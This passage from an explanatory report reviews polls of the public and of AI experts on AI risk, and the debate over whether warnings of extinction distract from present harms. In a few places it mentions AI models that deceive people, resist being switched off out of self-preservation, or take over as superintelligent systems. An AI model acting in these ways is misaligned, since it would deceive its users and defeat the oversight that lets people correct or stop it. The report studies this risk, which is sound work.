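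The party pattern is also recent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the national average had barely moved. President Trump's resistance to AI regulation may be part of the reason, since partisans often take cues from their leaders, but the figures alone can't establish this.

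Young Americans tend to be more negative about AI than older Americans. Ipsos found that 65% of adults under 30 considered it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In a survey conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports these figures.

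In another poll, conducted by YouGov (2026) at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 said AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older people. Among British university students, 43% considered AI positive for humanity, compared with 24% of all adults. Yet the students were also more likely to expect job losses to cause civil unrest, at 34% against 22%.

### What people want done

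Most Americans want more regulation. In the Ipsos poll, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Quinnipiac University found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

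Many of the same people may doubt that a government could regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center study from earlier in 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to do so, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry, which may help explain why the Quinnipiac wording did so well.

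In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Most members of both parties supported human control and worker protection, but people who share these goals may still disagree about how to reach them.

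Support was lower for the specific job measures in the British survey. 53% backed government-guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the same share backed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining. Among employers, 43% opposed the tax. 69% of workers were worried about the economic effects of job losses, so widespread fear of a harm does not guarantee equally broad support for a particular remedy.

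Opinion on slowing AI down depends heavily on what alternative the pollster offers. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September, and 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be bad (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already advanced enough to justify a pause. Among people who voted in 2024, 58% of Kamala Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed.

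A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found more support for a pause, at just under two-thirds in October 2025. The question specified an immediate pause "until safety is proven", which makes the pause sound temporary and its purpose hard to oppose. The two polls are also almost a year apart, so the wording is only one possible reason for the difference. Before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

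Opposition to data centres is among the firmest findings. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones nationally and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans and 78% of rural residents. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed one locally. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo.

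These votes are stronger evidence than poll answers because they had legal consequences, but they don't show what the country as a whole wants. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. Campaigners also tend to put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong.

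### Does support survive when people hear about the costs?

Support for AI safety mostly holds up even when poll questions mention a drawback. In Britain, 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation, more than supported retraining or the tax. Reuters reported that 73% of Americans thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% put the lead first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

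These questions pose a fairly mild trade-off. "Safely and responsibly" and "careful" are attractive words, and a forced choice hides the people who want both safety and a lead. The downside would also fall on the country or the industry. A harder test would ask whether people would accept more expensive services, a later medical treatment or the loss of an AI tool they use at work. When the Politico poll offered the potential benefits as a reason to continue building powerful AI, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters chose that side.

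People also agree less about how a country should regulate AI. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, which matters for any remedy that depends on a treaty. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

### How opinion has changed

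Comparing polls from different organisations rarely reveals a trend, even when their headlines look alike. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held that view in February and 16% were not sure. In September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but that poll's three substantive answers account for 99% of its sample. Some people who would have told Pew that they were unsure probably had to take a side in the later poll, so the similar figures don't show that opinion stayed the same.

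Asking the same question over time is a safer way to track opinion, and the results show that attitudes improved before they worsened. In June 2023, voters were almost evenly divided on whether AI programs such as ChatGPT were good or bad for America, with 35% saying good and 34% bad, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). "Good" led by 48% to 28% in July 2025, but by only 41% to 40% that December. Bentley University and Gallup also found that attitudes worsened after two years of improvement. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor, and Gallup found that young adults' views had become less favorable by the largest margin.

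Quinnipiac University found a larger rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Much of the growth in pessimism therefore came before the break-ins of summer 2026, so those events cannot explain it.

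Evidence of a further shift since the summer is weaker. In September, Reuters found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be chance. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of people who want more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, but two readings so far apart cannot show when the change happened.

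Polls from around the November elections cover narrower groups. Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between 26 October and 3 November. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), citing Axios, reported that 88% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies. The sample excludes Republicans, and a group that campaigns for AI regulation presented the results to party strategists.

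The Sacred Heart poll included people from both parties but covered only three north-eastern states. More than seven in ten respondents were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and more than half believed they had seen, during the campaign, political content that used AI. Neither figure measures how much deception took place. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after the same election that AI disinformation had again not become a direct problem.

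## How do AI experts rank the harms?

AI experts disagree about which harm comes first, partly because researchers ask them different questions, as in the public polls, and partly because researchers differ on who counts as an expert. Some researchers survey specialists in AI risk, while others survey the much larger group of scientists who publish AI research, many of whom have never worked on its dangers.

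### The Delphi study of 272 specialists

The most detailed ranking is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about the 24 risks in the MIT repository. They ran a Delphi study, in which anonymous experts answer in rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

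The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how much damage they expected over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

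The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as grave intangible harms such as the global collapse of democracy.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
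| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. It overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which covers what a model can do, such as deceive people or design a weapon, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the model itself.

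Experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, even with mitigations. Three are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for environmental harm is less certain than most because only 34 experts claimed knowledge of it, the fewest for any risk. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none fell below 5% with mitigations.

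### How the scoring affects the order

The top five harms are practically tied. Their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the 95% confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap.

False information made the top five and misalignment did not, although experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%. This can happen because average severity counts all five levels of harm, not only catastrophe. The table shows the scale for deaths and money, with two invented risks as examples.

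| Level (score) | Physical harm | Financial loss | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Minor (2) | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | 15% | 10% |
| Substantial (3) | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 25% | 38% |
| Severe (4) | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 30% | 40% |
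| Catastrophic (5) | Over a million deaths | $100 billion or more | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying each score by its percentage and adding the results gives 3.35 for risk A and 3.46 for risk B. B therefore ranks higher, even though A is twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

Ranking A and B by expected financial loss reverses the order. A has a 20% chance of losing at least $100 billion, so its expected loss is at least $20 billion. If a catastrophe costs exactly $100 billion, B's expected loss is at most about $14 billion, even with every severe outcome at the maximum of $10 billion. The scores rise by one point per level while the losses rise at least a hundredfold, so the average score gives little weight to the worst outcomes. A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters should look at the chance of catastrophe instead of the average score.

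### How far to trust the percentages

The definition of catastrophe covers very different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lasting worldwide authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that both are far worse than losing $100 billion. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. When two experts give power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe, one may therefore be imagining a costly monopoly and the other a global dictatorship.

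The percentages also cannot be combined into one overall risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated, which would put the chance between these two figures, but they did not ask the experts to estimate it.

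Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of future events, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's, so its estimates should be lower. Participants in the same tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

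The threshold may not explain the whole difference. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, do. However, a good record on elections or wars does not guarantee good judgement about an unprecedented disaster. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but a result of 20% would meet that standard even if the platforms' estimate were 2%.

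The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because some members nominated themselves and all of them rated risks in their own speciality, where concern may be highest. Of the panellists whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine panellists worked for frontier AI companies.

The fall in risk between the two scenarios is even harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. One expert could therefore have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but risks that start high can fall further.

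The figure for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, and the figure for power centralisation by about two fifths. This may mean the experts think a race is easier to restrain than a concentration of power. The experts were not asked which measures would work, so the study is evidence that they expect mitigation to help, but not that any particular measure would.

### Who is exposed, and who should act

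The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations were to each risk, and how responsible they were for addressing it. They gave AI users and members of the public affected by AI median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, but rated them at most moderately responsible. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Among industries, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

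This gap is common in other industries. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, so they depend on manufacturers and regulators to do it. Mandatory standards and legal liability give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues argue that comparable pressure on AI developers is new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its model safer falls behind competitors, while the benefits go mostly to other people. Saeri and colleagues see public measures, such as regulation and legal liability, as a way to change these incentives.

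The ratings support the claim that experts want developers and governments to act. They are weaker evidence about who is able to act, because a single responsibility score combined an actor's obligation, its ability and its part in causing the harm. A government could score highly because it ought to act, even if it lacks the staff or knowledge. Many Americans doubt that their own government could regulate AI.

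### Severity and concern give different rankings

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so the leading concern had only about twice that support.

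Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people outside the relevant field may notice some risks more easily, or that experts care about harms the severity scale does not fully capture. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is hard to place on a scale that mostly measures deaths, damage, lost money and violated rights. A severity ranking can miss harms that affect many people without causing a recognisable disaster.

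### What the wider research community worries about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories.

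No single worry dominated among researchers. The most common was malicious use, named by 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). More researchers named hype (5.1%) than alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%).

The question did not ask how likely extinction was, so the 3.4% does not mean that AI researchers dismiss the danger. Related worries are also split across several categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment together total at most 12%, since one answer could belong to up to three categories. That is slightly more than malicious use alone, but malicious use and misuse together total up to 20.5%. On any of these counts, most researchers put something other than loss of control first.

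O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers a list of possible harms and compared their choices with those of the British public in a 2023 survey. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

The survey's response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started it, but O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they invited. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The answers are also old for this subject, since they predate the break-ins of summer 2026.

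### AI Impacts and the question of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about extinction four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. The group invited 19,874 authors from leading AI conferences and a journal. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 of the responses.

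The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18.3% and the median 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous round, in 2023, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%. The average rose much less than the median, which can jump from 5% to 10% after a modest change in opinion if many people give round numbers.

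These figures are not comparable with those from the Delphi study. The AI Impacts question sets no time limit and covers only outcomes on the scale of extinction, while the Delphi study covers five years and includes financial disasters.

Like voters in the polls, the AI Impacts respondents could take extinction seriously and still worry more about other harms. The table shows the share who thought various scenarios over the next 30 years deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, alongside the closest categories from O'Donovan and colleagues' open question.

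| Harm | Substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts) | Main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 83% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, or malicious use | 69–72% | 10.6% |
| Greater inequality | 69–72% | 3.8% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals, or alignment and control | 46% | 4.0% |
| AI causing a catastrophe, or existential risk | 43% | 3.4% |

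The categories match only roughly, but both surveys rank loss of control below false information and malicious use, so the surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. The AI Impacts respondents were split on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. More research on AI safety had much broader support than a slowdown, with 72% in favor.

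Critics object to the extinction question itself. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and conceals their uncertainty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier round and regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know researchers' views on the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that people underestimate how robust her methods are because of misunderstandings.

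Small differences in wording had large effects on the survey's results, which is a reason for caution. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

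Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University, and their median answer was about 50%. Self-selection could skew surveys of researchers in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, while Saeri and colleagues suspect that worried experts are more likely to respond. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on.

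### Does familiarity with safety research explain the split?

Experts may disagree about extinction because sceptical researchers do not know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he invited. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Field asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.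 Among experts familiar with that idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

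It is also unclear whether familiarity with AI safety leads to worry or the reverse, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. There were at most about ten of them, but they knew the terms well and strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, so their answers could account for part of the difference between the familiar and unfamiliar groups.

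In a more direct test within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts had a clear effect on their views. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and reading a short passage is not the same as learning a subject. Still, the result does not support the idea that explaining the arguments would quickly lead the two sides to agree.

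Experts seem to disagree more deeply about what AI is. Field found that those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more worried about catastrophe. Anthis and colleagues found a similar debate over mind in their interviews.

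Researchers' main worries also differ with their expectations about future progress. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%.

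The two sides in Field's survey partly agreed. Of all the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also considered those risks overstated. A person can hold both views, for example by thinking that a 1% chance of disaster deserves attention but that public warnings imply a much higher chance.

### More recent answers

Some researchers now emphasise the risk of using AI to automate AI research, which could make progress much faster and harder to supervise. The MIT list has no separate entry for this risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They most often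 worried that it would concentrate power and that companies would make rapid advances in secret. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Because the interviews were about this subject, they cannot show how it would rank on a longer list of risks.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. This is one of the few surveys with answers from after that summer's break-ins. Most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its spread through society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to have a good effect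 on humanity in the long term. Because the sample is small and there is no matching survey from before the summer, these results cannot show whether the break-ins changed researchers' minds.

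## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics do more than rank present harms above extinction. They think that talk of extinction makes the present harms worse by using up attention that regulators, funders and journalists would otherwise give to fraud, bias and lost privacy. This "distraction argument" has three premises:

1. Attention is limited. A parliament has only so many days for AI, a foundation only so much money, and a newspaper only so many reporters.
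2. Warnings of extinction take a large share of that attention.
3. As a result, present harms get fewer rules and less money than they otherwise would.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The other two are claims about cause and effect, and they need evidence.

### The case that warnings distract

The most persuasive version of the argument is about who sets the agenda, and it can hold even if nobody forgets about fraud. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The journal's editors thought such narratives encouraged countries to race for powerful AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risks and rules. An executive who warns about future systems can appear responsible while accepting few limits on the products the company sells today.

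Other critics focus on the sources of information about AI. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that AI policy must be based on relevant research, and that too much of what passes for research comes from company laboratories or academics with disproportionate industry funding. AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers.

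Whether warnings distract is a separate question from whether they are right, since even a true warning can crowd out other news, and not every false warning gets noticed.

### Do the premises hold?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of warnings about catastrophe. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

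- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the warnings, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms.
- **Executives dominate the policy debate.** They are prominent, but they had power and resources before the warnings began. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down.
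- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** The evidence for this is limited. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company took the feature offline.
- **Politicians legislate for the future.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced material from training data, which could do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

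Their case shows more convincingly that the critics lack evidence than that they are wrong. It relies on a handful of mostly American examples, one of which has since lost its force. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

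Growing attention to present harms would not refute the argument either. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a year, 60 of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then help make AI a bigger subject, and the next year the paper runs 300 stories, 120 of them on present harms. The number of stories on present harms has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. Neither figure shows whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms, because that depends on how many such stories the paper would have run without the warnings.

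### What the experiments found

An experiment can answer that kind of question by comparing people who see warnings with people who don't. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the online panel Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, and their impact if they occurred.

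The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-values account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment some would probably look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (P < 0.01) | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale (P = 0.01); +0.31 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.25) |
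| Capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale (P < 0.01) | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (P = 0.22); +0.14 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.37) | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.051) | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale (P = 0.67) |

If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from present harms, the last three rows of the table would show lower ratings, but only one figure is lower. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Existential headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still thought it more capable of causing immediate harms and rated those harms as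 more likely.

These results are good evidence against a large, consistent effect on how worried people are. They can't rule out a small effect, or one from hearing such warnings for years, since each participant read only five items. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between the two kinds of harm, as a minister with time for only one AI bill would have to.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study does not prove this, because its experiments did not examine laws, budgets or newsrooms.

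### Laws, budgets and newsrooms

Evidence about institutions is patchier. The second premise looks weak for the press. From 2022 to 2024, socioeconomic harm and malicious use came up far more often in news coverage than AI system safety, the category that includes extinction.

Internet searches suggest that the public did not pay much attention to extinction either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used Google Trends to compare searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. There was a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a Californian teenager. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. Search data are volatile, however,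 and reveal little about what legislators do.

The third premise remains open for governments and funders. The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits prioritise warming over habitat loss. The *International AI Safety Report* is a harder case for them because its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and other present harms. Other assessments may cover these harms instead, but the omission would be a real loss if governments gave those assessments less weight.

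Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding after the warnings of 2023. This is evidence that support did not collapse, but nobody knows how much those organisations would have received without the warnings.

### A message test, and what it can prove

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have concluded that they should talk about other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that the risk exists and want public pressure for rules that would reduce it. To find out which messages would create that pressure, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

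A survey tested which messages would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and those about existential risk came last overall.

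Because the method forces people to choose, it gives only relative scores. Some theme has to come last, even if every message would move people to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one unpopular line, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality, lowered the average for mental health. The survey did not record whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

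The test's main limitation is that it measured persuasion, and a persuasive message can mislead people about how common a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories partly because of the "availability heuristic", people's habit of judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that reports of a teenager's suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. Likewise, the low score for existential risk is poor evidence that the risk is small. Governments should therefore not use these results to set priorities, though campaigners can reasonably use them to choose a slogan.

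### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

In the distraction argument, the two kinds of harm compete for attention. If present harms make a later catastrophe more likely, much of that competition disappears.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an *existential risk factor*. This is something that may not threaten humanity's survival directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

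They argue that existing AI can play the same role even if no system is as capable as a human. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could discourage cooperation and safety precautions. Very large technology companies can resist governments, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. Widespread surveillance gives states more power over their citizens.

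An example with invented numbers shows how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe global shock within ten years and, if it happens, a 1% chance that society never recovers. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.3%. If disinformation and distrust raise the chance of failing to recover to 5%, the risk of permanent collapse rises to 1.5%, five times as high, even though the shock itself is no more likely.

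Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the second route to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

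Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

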